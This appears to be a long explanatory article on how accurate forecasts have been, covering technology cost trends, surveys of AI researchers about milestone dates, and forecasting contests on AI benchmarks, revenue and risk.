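Farmer and Lafond found that faster progress is also noisier, so dates are only slightly easier to predict for technologies that improve faster. Their fitted line gives a K of about 0.10 for a technology whose log cost falls by 0.10 a year and 0.40 for one that improves five times as fast. With ten years of data and a ten-year lead time, the standard error equals about 4.3 years of progress for the slower technology and 3.6 for the faster one.

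### Testing the formula

Farmer and Lafond had cost records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 that had clearly improved, from transistors and DNA sequencing to polystyrene and Japanese beer. For each technology, they forecast costs up to 20 years ahead from every possible starting year, using only the five most recent yearly changes at that point. This produced 6,391 forecasts to compare with the real costs.

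The errors grew with lead time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. This is probably because shocks come in runs, so that a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. Farmer and Lafond added a term for this and set its strength so that the predicted errors matched the observed ones. With that term, the distribution of errors also had the predicted shape. In the ten-year example, the adjustment raises the factor that covers two-thirds of outcomes from 2.0 to 2.4 and the factor that covers 80% of outcomes from 2.4 to 3.1. The simple formula's ranges are therefore likely to be too narrow.

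The adjustment was tuned to the same errors it explains, so the good fit is partly a result of the tuning. When estimated from the individual cost records, the adjustment was much weaker on average, and with that average value the model's predicted spread did not match the data.

They also chose the 53 technologies using the full record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. The 13 they dropped included crude oil and nuclear electricity, which did not get cheaper over the period. The test therefore shows how reliable trends are for technologies that did improve. Someone forecasting the costs of both solar and nuclear power in 1970 would have faced more uncertainty than the test shows.

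Within the sample, the trends were not clearly too optimistic or too pessimistic at lead times of up to 11 years. At longer lead times, progress was slightly slower than predicted, although there is less data.

### Solar power

A watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 dollars) and $0.82 in 2013. From that record, Farmer and Lafond forecast that prices would keep falling by about 10% a year. This implies a price of roughly $0.15 in 2030, also in 2013 dollars, which can't be checked yet. They gave a 5% chance that the 2030 price would be no lower than the 2013 price.

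Experts have often forecast technology costs less accurately than trend models. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of American nuclear power costs were too low by about a factor of three for several decades. Forecasts for solar power usually underestimated progress. *Comparing Expert Elicitation and Model-Based Probabilistic Technology Cost Forecasts for the Energy Transition* (2021), by Jing Meng, Rupert Way and colleagues, compares forecasts from experts and trend models with the actual costs of six energy technologies in 2019. The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' median forecasts were closer to it. But both methods underestimated progress for almost all the technologies.

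Extrapolating a trend works less well for predicting how much of a technology people will install than for predicting its cost. Farmer and Lafond extrapolated the growth of solar energy and found that it could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. They contrasted this with an International Energy Agency scenario in which solar would generate 16% of the world's electricity in 2050. In 2024 solar supplied about 7% of electricity, and electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use, so the extrapolation will be far too high. The agency's figure now looks too low, since solar's share of electricity roughly doubled in the three years to 2024. Farmer and Lafond had warned that production strays from exponential growth more than cost does.

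### Hydrogen and carbon capture

Two forecasts from a 2022 tournament on risks to humanity were too optimistic, the opposite of the mistake experts made about solar power. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares them with the outcomes for 2024. One was a forecast of the cost of green hydrogen, which is made with renewable electricity. The median superforecaster expected $4.50 a kilogram and the median expert in the field expected $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50.

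The other question concerned machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air. Superforecasters expected them to capture 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The machines captured 0.01 million, so the forecasts were too high by factors of 32 and 60. The experts were further off than the superforecasters on both questions.

The hydrogen error is too large to attribute to the ordinary noise of an established technology. For a technology as noisy as solar modules, with ten years of data, the simple formula gives a standard error of a factor of 1.3 at a lead time of two years, while the experts were off by a factor of 2.1. But green hydrogen had no price record like solar power's, and a forecaster who allowed for that would have given a much wider range. Carbon capture was even harder to forecast, because when an industry consists of a few small plants, its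 total output depends largely on whether the next big plant opens on time.

Two misses about climate technology in the same year are thin evidence that forecasters are generally too hopeful about new technologies. The tournament's wider results give a better reason for caution. On the 38 questions with known outcomes, including some on weapons and AI, individual forecasters did no better than a forecast of "no change" or a simple extension of the trend. The median of all participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than the typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat "no change", but it did not beat the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the questions favoured these simple rules, because many were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen.

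## Surveys asking AI researchers when milestones will arrive

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, led surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, using nearly identical questions each time. Respondents gave dates and probabilities for specific milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel, and for machines outperforming people at everything. Most old technology predictions, by contrast, came without probabilities, and few forecasters answered the same question twice.

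### Who answered

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21%) responded. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, describe the next two surveys. In 2022 they invited a random half of the authors from the same two conferences, and 738 (17%) took part. In 2023 they invited about 20,000 authors from six conferences and journals, offering each $50, and 2,778 (15%) took part.

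Such rates are normal for large expert surveys. AI Impacts' *FAQ* cites another recent survey of AI researchers with a response rate of 4%. A low rate distorts the results only if non-respondents would have given different answers. Their opinions are unknown, but Grace's teams looked up public information about samples of them. In 2016, respondents averaged 2,741 citations and 8.6 years in the field, compared with 4,528 citations and 11.1 years for non-respondents. In 2023, researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee. Neither citations nor seniority made much difference to the dates people gave.

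In 2023, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task 11 years earlier than other respondents did. People in Asia were only 84% as likely as average to respond, but they made up 39% of respondents to that question whose region was known. Raising their share to about 46%, to match their share of those invited, would bring the combined date forward by roughly a year at most.

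People with strong views might also have been more likely to take part, but they probably did not drive the results. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and just 7.6% of respondents in 2023 said they had thought "a great deal" about when human-level AI would arrive. Most of these experts were therefore answering a question they had not studied closely.

### Turning answers into one date

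Each respondent gives three points for a milestone, such as a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. The researchers fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) as closely as possible to those points, which gives that person's probability for every year. They then average the curves. If Fᵢ(t) is person i's probability that the milestone arrives by year t, the combined probability from N people is

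F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)] / N

The headline date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%. This method can handle people who answer "never". A single such answer would make an average of years meaningless, but here it only adds one curve that stays near zero.

The combined date can differ from every respondent's own forecast. If half the respondents give a 90% chance that a milestone arrives by 2040 and the other half give a 10% chance, the average is 50% and the headline date is 2040, although no respondent gave a 50% chance by that year. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting curves to the responses and combining those curves both require judgement calls.

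### How the wording changes the date

Half of the respondents name the years by which they think a milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The other half receive fixed years and give a probability for each. The two wordings should produce the same forecasts, because someone who names 2040 for a 50% chance should answer "50%" when asked about 2040. But in all three surveys, people who received fixed years gave later forecasts. In 2023, the forecast date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2040 among those who named years and 2057 among those who gave probabilities. Grace and colleagues got their headline date of 2047 by averaging across the two wordings, because earlier research gave no clear guidance on which was more accurate.

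Changing what the question describes has an even larger effect. Most respondents received a question about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others received one about "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines could perform every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The table shows when the combined probability reached 50%.

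| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The two dates seem inconsistent. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job too. Respondents were told in both questions to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt, so slow adoption should not explain the gap. Grace and colleagues do not know the cause but note two other differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular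 jobs may have reminded people of obstacles that did not come to mind when they read "every task".

The 2023 survey also provided a third, rough estimate. Respondents said how much of the distance to human-level performance their area had covered since they entered it. Extending that pace gave a median of 19 years, much closer to the 24 years from the question about tasks than to the 93 years from the question about occupations.

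### Thirteen years in fourteen months

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. It then moved from 2060 to 2047 in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. Over the same fourteen months, the forecast date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier.

The change in who received invitations does not explain the shift. In 2023, authors from the two original conferences gave nearly the same date as the full sample. The shift also appears among just the people who named years, whose typical answer was about 12 years earlier, with a margin of error from 8 to 17 years. So the trend is more reliable than the dates themselves, which depend heavily on the wording of the question.

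Expectations had also moved the other way, toward later dates. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that contacted some of the 2016 respondents again. Their combined date had changed from 2062 to 2076.

A predicted date that moves 13 years in little more than a year is not accurate to within a few years and goes out of date quickly, even though a large change can be reasonable after major news. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report drafted mainly by language models, take some reassurance from the fact that forecasts from prediction markets and models based on computing power also moved earlier. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the forecasters were all watching the same AI systems come out.

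### Scoring the 2016 milestones

Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive cannot be scored yet, but forecasts for many of the 32 narrower milestones can. In 2016, between 24 and 52 people forecast each milestone, and the combined forecast put 20 of them within ten years.

In 2023, Scott Alexander graded the researchers' 2016 forecasts with the help of three judges for *Through a Glass Darkly*, an article in the magazine *Asterisk*. He concluded that the forecasts were about right, with six milestones arriving earlier than the median forecast and six later. Only one result fell outside the researchers' 90% range. They had been confident that AI would beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds by then, and it had not.

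His table supports a more mixed verdict. By his count AI had reached 11 milestones, and the median forecasts he used also placed 11 in 2023 or earlier, so the researchers had judged the overall pace very well. But only five milestones were on both lists, and someone picking 11 at random would have matched about four. AI was ahead of the forecasts in writing simple Python programs, answering open-ended questions and explaining moves in games, but behind them in folding laundry, playing StarCraft and handling telephone banking. A 2023 post on the AI blog Planned Obsolescence, which the journalist Kelsey Piper helped to draft, found the same pattern. The 2016 forecasts were reasonably well calibrated overall, but progress was slower than expected in games and robotics and faster in language and programming.

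Some of the late milestones may not have been late. The later surveys define a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could choose to get AI to do it within a year, whereas Alexander counted what AI had actually done. Large labs had little reason to build an Angry Birds champion, so the lack of one does not prove the forecast was wrong.

### Two milestones that depend on the judge

One milestone was to write an essay for a high-school history class that would get high grades and pass plagiarism detectors. Alexander says AI reached it in 2023, exactly when researchers expected according to the median he used. The combined date that Grace and colleagues published is 2026, which would make AI about three years early. The result also depends on what counts as a plagiarism detector. In 2016 these detectors looked for copied text, which a chatbot can easily avoid producing. Schools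 have since adopted software meant to recognise AI writing. If that software counts, the arrival date is unsettled because it depends on which product the judge has in mind.

The other example is a milestone in mathematical research, which requires AI to prove theorems "routinely and autonomously" that top journals would publish, and to come up with the theorems itself. In 2016 the researchers' combined forecast was 2059. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026. If the proofs are what mainly count, the milestone arrived 33 years early. A stricter reading could exclude these results because people had posed the problems, so AI had not shown that it could come up with the theorems, but even then 2059 looks far too late.

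Whether a milestone has been reached can be a close call. Alexander marks transcribing speech as well as a person and recreating a filmed scene from a new angle as reached in his table of 2016 forecasts, but as not reached in his table of 2022 forecasts.

### The 2022 forecasts

The 2022 respondents seem to have done much worse. Alexander found that nine milestones had arrived earlier than they expected and none later. But he was writing about a year after the survey and the earliest median date was 2024, so no milestone could have been late yet.

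The probabilities are better evidence. The researchers had given eight of the nine milestones less than a 10% chance of arriving so soon. If they had been well calibrated, about three of the 32 milestones should have arrived that early. However, ChatGPT alone accounted for five of the eight surprises, so they were not independent.

AI had already met three of the nine milestones before the survey began. In 2019 a program called Pluribus beat leading professionals at poker, and all three judges agreed that this met the milestone of playing well enough to win the World Series of Poker. The 2022 respondents put that milestone in 2027. They may have assumed that, because the question was about the future, it referred to something harder than what AI had already done. But that cannot explain why they forecast four to ten years for the five milestones that ChatGPT met three months after the survey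 closed.

Alexander suggests that people choose a delay that sounds suitable for a hard problem, whatever the year. If a milestone arrives in 2023, someone who always says "six years" is off by one year in 2016 and by five in 2022. The data partly support him. The median milestone's expected date moved three years later over the six years between the surveys, and it would have moved six if researchers had repeated the same delays. The 2016 group may therefore have been more accurate than the 2022 group because of luck rather than skill.

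### Mathematics by late 2026

The 2016 forecasts look worse now than they did when Alexander scored them, because some of the most distant milestones have arrived or nearly arrived. The researchers forecast 2059 for research, and they expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a hard mathematics contest for undergraduates, in about 2050. AI that can solve long-standing research problems can presumably match those entrants too. These errors of two or three decades are far larger than the delays of a few years that Alexander found for laundry and games.

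Researchers had corrected some of this by 2022. According to Alexander, their median forecast was 2027 for the Putnam and 2037 for research. But they remained much too cautious about famous problems. In 2023 AI Impacts added a milestone in which AI receives a list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and solves one without further human input. Respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it reached this milestone. Todd reports that the median forecast for the milestone was about 2054 in the December 2024 survey, which had more than 1,000 respondents. He says AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, less than two years after that survey, although formal validation could take several years. Todd was also far off, having given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

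### Is human-level AI always 20 years away?

People often dismiss all such dates on the grounds that experts have always said human-level AI is a couple of decades away. The best-known evidence comes from Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who analysed 95 predictions in 2012 and found that more than a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead. Alexander mentions a similar rule, named after the writer Charles Platt, that predictions always put it about 30 years ahead.

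A third of predictions is a noticeable cluster but far from "always". Published predictions are also a skewed sample, since people who expect AI soon have more reason to write about it. Surveys reduce this bias, and the wait they report has not stayed constant. Respondents expected high-level machine intelligence in 45 years in the 2016 survey, 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. Among the 2016 respondents who answered again in 2019, the expected wait grew from 46 years to 57.

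Older surveys are hard to add to this series because they define the milestone differently. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 about when a machine would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Grace's definition requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people, so the same expert should give a later date for it.

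### Do researchers underestimate progress?

Todd argues that almost everyone, including AI researchers, has recently underestimated the pace of progress. The surveys support this for language and mathematics, as do forecasting contests on AI benchmarks and early results from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of forecasters that Todd joined in 2025. The errors since 2022 have been large, and most have been underestimates.

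The 2016 survey is the main evidence against a general bias. When Alexander and Planned Obsolescence checked its forecasts, they correctly found that about as many were too early as too late. Errors in different fields cancelled out, though the mathematical results have since shifted the balance towards forecasts that were too late. The differences between fields still matter when correcting the surveys, because making every date earlier in 2016 would have improved the forecasts for essays and theorems but worsened the one for folding laundry.

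## Forecasting contests on AI benchmarks, 2021 and 2022

Benchmark scores are harder to dispute than milestones such as writing a good history essay, and forecasters can learn within a year whether they were right. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, started a contest to predict the best score AI would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. He recruited forecasters through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Each benchmark attracted 60 to 70 participants and had a $5,000 prize pool for the four years, or about $20 per person for each year's forecast.

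### The first year's results

Two of the benchmarks tested language models. MATH consists of problems from competitions for strong high-school students and is not multiple choice. Planned Obsolescence reports that computer science students scored between 40% and 90% on it, while the best model scored about 7% when the benchmark came out in early 2021. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from school level to professional exams. Random guessing would score about 25%, and experts in each subject would score about 90%. The other two benchmarks tested whether models could recognise actions in videos and whether they could classify images slightly altered to fool them.

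| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome | Inside the 90% range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| Videos | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

If the ranges had been calibrated and the questions independent, the chance of two or more misses in four would have been about 5%. The size of the MATH error is stronger evidence against the forecasts. Participants gave full probability distributions, and they thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. Their point forecasts for later years were 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, so AI made almost four years of expected progress in under eleven months. Steinhardt had found even the 2025 forecast surprisingly high.

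Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution people could enter, and the prizes were small. Neither explains the MATH result. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, about $2,500 for a forecast using software without that limit, and Samotsvety gave only about a 25% chance that the MATH score would pass 50% by 2026. *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020-2022* describes missing badly on two of the contest's questions and still finishing 70th of 146, because the other participants had missed badly too.

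### How the MATH score jumped

Google set the record with its language model Minerva and published the result on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed. The previous best score was about 7%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high if the question had closed a day earlier.

*Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) traced Minerva's success to several changes. The model wrote out its reasoning step by step before answering. It also produced many solutions to each problem and chose the most common answer, which added almost 17 points. This works because there are many ways to get a problem wrong, so wrong answers tend to differ. Google had also trained the model further on mathematical text, including formulas that earlier web-scraping methods often discarded. Size mattered less, since the largest version scored only 7 points higher than one about a ninth as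 big.

"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" had warned that scores were rising very slowly with model size, and that substantial progress would need new methods if this continued. The warning was right, but forecasters also had to judge how soon someone would find those methods. A reasonable forecast in 2021 would have had two peaks, one near the existing score in case nobody found them and another much higher. If the chance of a breakthrough was 25%, the median would still have been low, perhaps close to 12.7%, but a 90% range would have extended well into the higher scores. The point forecast was therefore easier to defend than the forecasters' near-certainty that the score would stay below 20%.

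Scores on other benchmarks had often risen very sharply soon after publication. On LAMBADA, an earlier language test, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

### Short histories and S-curves

Benchmark scores cannot rise in a straight line forever, because they stop at 100%. They often follow an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as only the hardest questions remain. A simple version is

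score(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where t₀ is the date at which the score reaches 50% and k sets the speed. If a score starts at 7% and k is 1 per year, the scores in the next five years are 17%, 36%, 60%, 80% and 92%. The yearly gain more than doubles before it shrinks, so a forecaster who extends the first year's gain will be much too cautious, and one who extends the third year's gain will soon be too optimistic.

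Hypermind's participants seem to have allowed for this. An S-curve that starts at 6.9% in August 2021 with a k of 0.7 gives 12%, 22%, 36% and 53% for the contest's four dates, close to their forecasts of 12.7%, 21%, 31% and 52%. Their curve had a plausible shape but rose too slowly, and they could not have estimated its speed from one early score. The actual scores rose as if k were about 3 up to June 2022 and about 0.8 over the following year, so they did not follow a single curve.

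Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) found a smoother pattern by plotting scores against training compute instead of date. Across 36 model sizes, overall performance on MMLU and another broad benchmark was consistent with an S-curve. This pattern helps forecasters when most progress comes from larger training runs, but much of Minerva's gain came from new methods. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) points out that even a forecaster who is sure a curve will flatten may not know when.

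Extending past trends would not have made the 2021 forecasts more accurate. MATH had only one dated score, so there was no trend to extend, and a "no change" forecast of 6.9% would have been slightly less accurate than the forecasters' 12.7%. For MMLU, a line through the scores of GPT-3 in July 2020 (43.9%) and UnifiedQA that October (48.9%) reaches about 90% by June 2022, which is 22 points too high, while the forecasters were 10 points too low. Adding a specially trained version of GPT-3, which scored 53.9% in July 2020, removes the upward trend.

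### The forecasts for 2023

By mid-2022 forecasters had more past results to extrapolate from, and Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023 after an hour-long exercise with his research group. He combined past trends with estimates of how much each possible improvement might add. He also estimated that about 1.7 major language-model papers came out each year, which implied an 18% chance of a year with none. His median forecast for MATH was 73%, with an 80% range of 55% to 90%.

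His working lets readers compare simple trends with the forecasts people made that summer. The last column is the average of the two absolute errors, in percentage points.

| Forecast | MATH | MMLU | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 50.3% | 67.5% | 19 |
| Hypermind median, July 2022 | 64.1% | 72.5% | 10 |
| Steinhardt's median | 73% | 82% | 4 |
| Past trend, slowed | 71% | 85% | 1 |
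| Past trend, not slowed | 85.1% | 89% | 9 |
| Outcome | 69.6% | 86.4% | |

The slowed trend was the most accurate, but it relied on Steinhardt's guess, based on other benchmarks, that progress would be 60% as fast as before on MATH and 75% as fast on MMLU. An S-curve through the two MATH scores would have given 88%, a worse forecast than the straight line's. Extrapolation was easier on MMLU, which had a longer record. Steinhardt's MMLU trends started from 74.2%, the score he thought researchers could reach by combining the strengths of two existing models. But a straight line through the published scores of GPT-3 in 2020 and DeepMind's Chinchilla in March 2022 also gives about 85%.

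The MATH comparison depends on the contest's rules. The winning score came from an OpenAI paper that also described a better way of choosing among solutions. That method added about 10 points, but the higher score did not count because the method used training data that the rules excluded. If it had counted, the unslowed trend would have been about 5 points too high and the slowed trend about 9 points too low, making the unslowed trend the more accurate of the two.

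Steinhardt (2023) reviewed his forecasts and the reasoning behind them in *AI Forecasting: Two Years In*. The outcomes fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. He found that he had identified most of the sources of improvement on MATH but had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data. He judged that Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from its users, did slightly better than he did. Hypermind did worst, with an MMLU result far outside its predicted distribution for the second year in a row.

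He called both himself and Metaculus well calibrated, but two outcomes are too few to show that. He had also moved his MATH forecast towards the Metaculus median, so their results were not independent.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a larger contest, ran from June to October 2022. Its participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, mostly specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or other risks to humanity. They answered questions, exchanged arguments in teams and revised their forecasts, with rewards for both accuracy and persuasiveness. Of the 172 questions, 38 had known answers by mid-2025.

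The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, reports the probabilities that each group gave to four AI results. For test scores, these are presumably the probabilities of a score at least as high as the actual one. QuALITY tests understanding of long texts, and the International Mathematical Olympiad is the leading mathematics contest for high-school students.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
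|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more, partly because they were slow to take account of Minerva. In the first stage of the tournament, held around the time of Minerva's release, they gave only about a 5% chance that the best MATH score would pass 55% by 2024. Minerva had already reached 50.3%. They later raised their forecasts, but not by enough. *Hurtling through 2026* reports that several AI systems achieved perfect scores on the Olympiad in July 2026, a year after the gold-medal systems had all failed to solve the hardest problem.

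Participants also expected AI companies to spend far less than they did. According to Planned Obsolescence, both groups thought the most expensive training run of 2030 would cost only about $100 million to $180 million. Their forecasts for 2024 had already proved too low by mid-2023. Some participants had argued that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for years and that companies were cutting budgets. The experts' first forecasts were much higher, but exchanging arguments led them to lower their forecasts, which made them less accurate.

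### Superforecasters, experts and medians

Superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. The experts' advantage on AI questions did not extend to the full set, which included questions on weapons and climate technology. Both groups were much more accurate than a sample of the educated public, which scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

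Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, that is like moving from the 50th percentile of participants to the 84th. But neither the median nor individual participants beat a simple extension of the trend.

Taking the median of several forecasts helps when people err in different directions. Suppose a score turns out to be 50% and four people forecast 30%, 45%, 60% and 70%. Their average error is about 14 points, but the median, 52.5%, is off by only 2.5. If they instead forecast 8%, 10%, 15% and 20%, the median is off by 37.5 points, slightly more than their average error. The 2021 forecasts for MATH were too low in the same way, so combining 60 or 70 of them did not help.

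In 2022, Steinhardt had the impression that machine-learning researchers underestimated progress even more than Hypermind's forecasters did. A year later, he thought the experts had done better than the superforecasters. He suggested that the researchers who enter contests may be unusually good forecasters, and that people think harder about a formal forecast than about a casual remark. Selection may also have affected the tournament's results. According to a comment on the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), 51% of experts and 19% of superforecasters dropped out, so the experts who stayed may not have been typical of their fields.

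Sarma and colleagues propose tracking which kinds of forecaster are best calibrated on AI questions and using the results to weight longer-range forecasts. They cite Steinhardt's ranking, but it is based on only two benchmarks. They also describe Hypermind's participants as superforecasters, although anyone could sign up for the second round.

### How much four questions can show

If the four AI results had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But the results shared a cause, the rapid improvement of language models. If the least likely result could happen only when the other three did, the chance of all four would be 2.3% by the superforecasters' probabilities and 8.6% by the experts'. The superforecasters' probabilities look poor even then, but a single unusually fast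 period for language models could account for much of the difference between the forecasts and the results.

The same problem affects the comparison between the groups. The four results together were about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters' if each counts as a separate yes-or-no event, but only two to four times as likely if they all reflect one surprise. This is some evidence that AI experts were better at forecasting AI benchmarks in 2022, but it is too weak to establish a general rule.

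Nor did forecasters always underestimate AI. Open Philanthropy cites an analysis from July 2021 of 64 AI questions on Metaculus, which found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected too much progress. Those questions closed before the jump in language models. Median forecasts in a later survey about 2025 were also much closer to the outcomes on most benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

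### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

The tournament's organisers hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run forecasts to trust. The median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The two groups disagreed most about the risk from AI. But individual participants' accuracy on the 38 short-run questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risk.

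This does not show that the two camps' risk estimates are equally good. The participants most and least worried about AI had largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators, so the answers to such questions could do little to show which camp was more accurate. Many of the 38 questions also had nothing to do with AI, and accuracy about nuclear weapons or hydrogen prices is weak evidence of understanding AI risk.

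More questions will close in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The result would favour the experts' forecast by nine to one if he has, but the superforecasters' by only about 1.09 to one if he has not.

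## Panels forecasting AI in 2025 and 2026

By the end of 2024, forecasters had seen how badly participants in earlier contests had underestimated language models. AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked volunteers what AI would achieve by the end of 2025, and their answers give one measure of whether forecasters had adjusted. In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began a longer project, putting new questions to a panel of experts every month.

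### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. There were 421 participants, mostly recruited through X and AI Digest's newsletter. They forecast scores on five benchmarks:

- RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that 0 matches the starting code and 1 matches a solution by human experts.
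- SWE-bench Verified has 500 real problems from software projects.
- Cybench uses tasks from professional hacking competitions.
- OSWorld tests simple computer jobs, such as adding page numbers to a document.
- FrontierMath has very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check.

They also forecast the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the share of Americans who would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem.

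| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Public concern | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The values in brackets include OpenAI's o3 model, announced in December 2024 while the survey was open.

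On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecast was off by 10 points on average. A forecast of no change from the latest starting values would have been off by 30 points. In 2021, Hypermind's forecasters missed the MATH score by 38 points at a similar lead time.

The largest benchmark error was on Cybench. Some respondents expected AI companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores because these might attract scrutiny. Others called the benchmark hard but didn't extend its past trend. On SWE-bench Verified, the median forecast was too high, partly because respondents knew that companies were working hard to raise their scores and expected those scores to get close to the maximum within the year.

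The FrontierMath forecast was very close to the outcome, partly by luck, because two errors largely cancelled out. The median was about 30% too low among people who answered before o3 and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards. The starting value of 24% came from OpenAI's own test, but Epoch AI's test determined the outcome. Epoch AI's best score for o3 was 18.7%, so anyone who added a year's expected progress to 24% started too high.

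Some of the outcomes are also uncertain. Epoch AI first recorded 66.3% for OSWorld and later revised it to 72.6%, which raised the forecast's error from 6 points to nearly 13. Most of OSWorld's tasks had changed in July 2025, so scores from before and after the change are hard to compare. The RE-Bench result came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI might have scored higher.

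Respondents could also give 80% ranges, and more than a third did. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained the outcome, averaging 81%. These ranges were much better calibrated than the overprecise ones Moore and Healy describe, although people who chose to give a range may have been unusually careful. For revenue, only 58% of the ranges contained the outcome. These figures are based on only six outcomes.

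Respondents had more difficulty estimating the probability that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Many respondents had doubted that AI could give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons. A fourth question, about persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025.

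### Stale baselines and AI revenue

The revenue forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9. Annualised revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so it exceeds the year's total at a fast-growing company. Some respondents may have forecast the year's total by mistake, but Epoch AI doubts that this explains much of the error. Of the 33 people who explained their answers, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue and two to the full year.

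A bigger problem was that the form's starting value of $4.7 billion used a figure for OpenAI from August 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $5.5 billion and Anthropic's about $0.9 billion, a total of $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the figure on the form. If respondents had applied the same multiple to $6.4 billion, they would have forecast about $22 billion.

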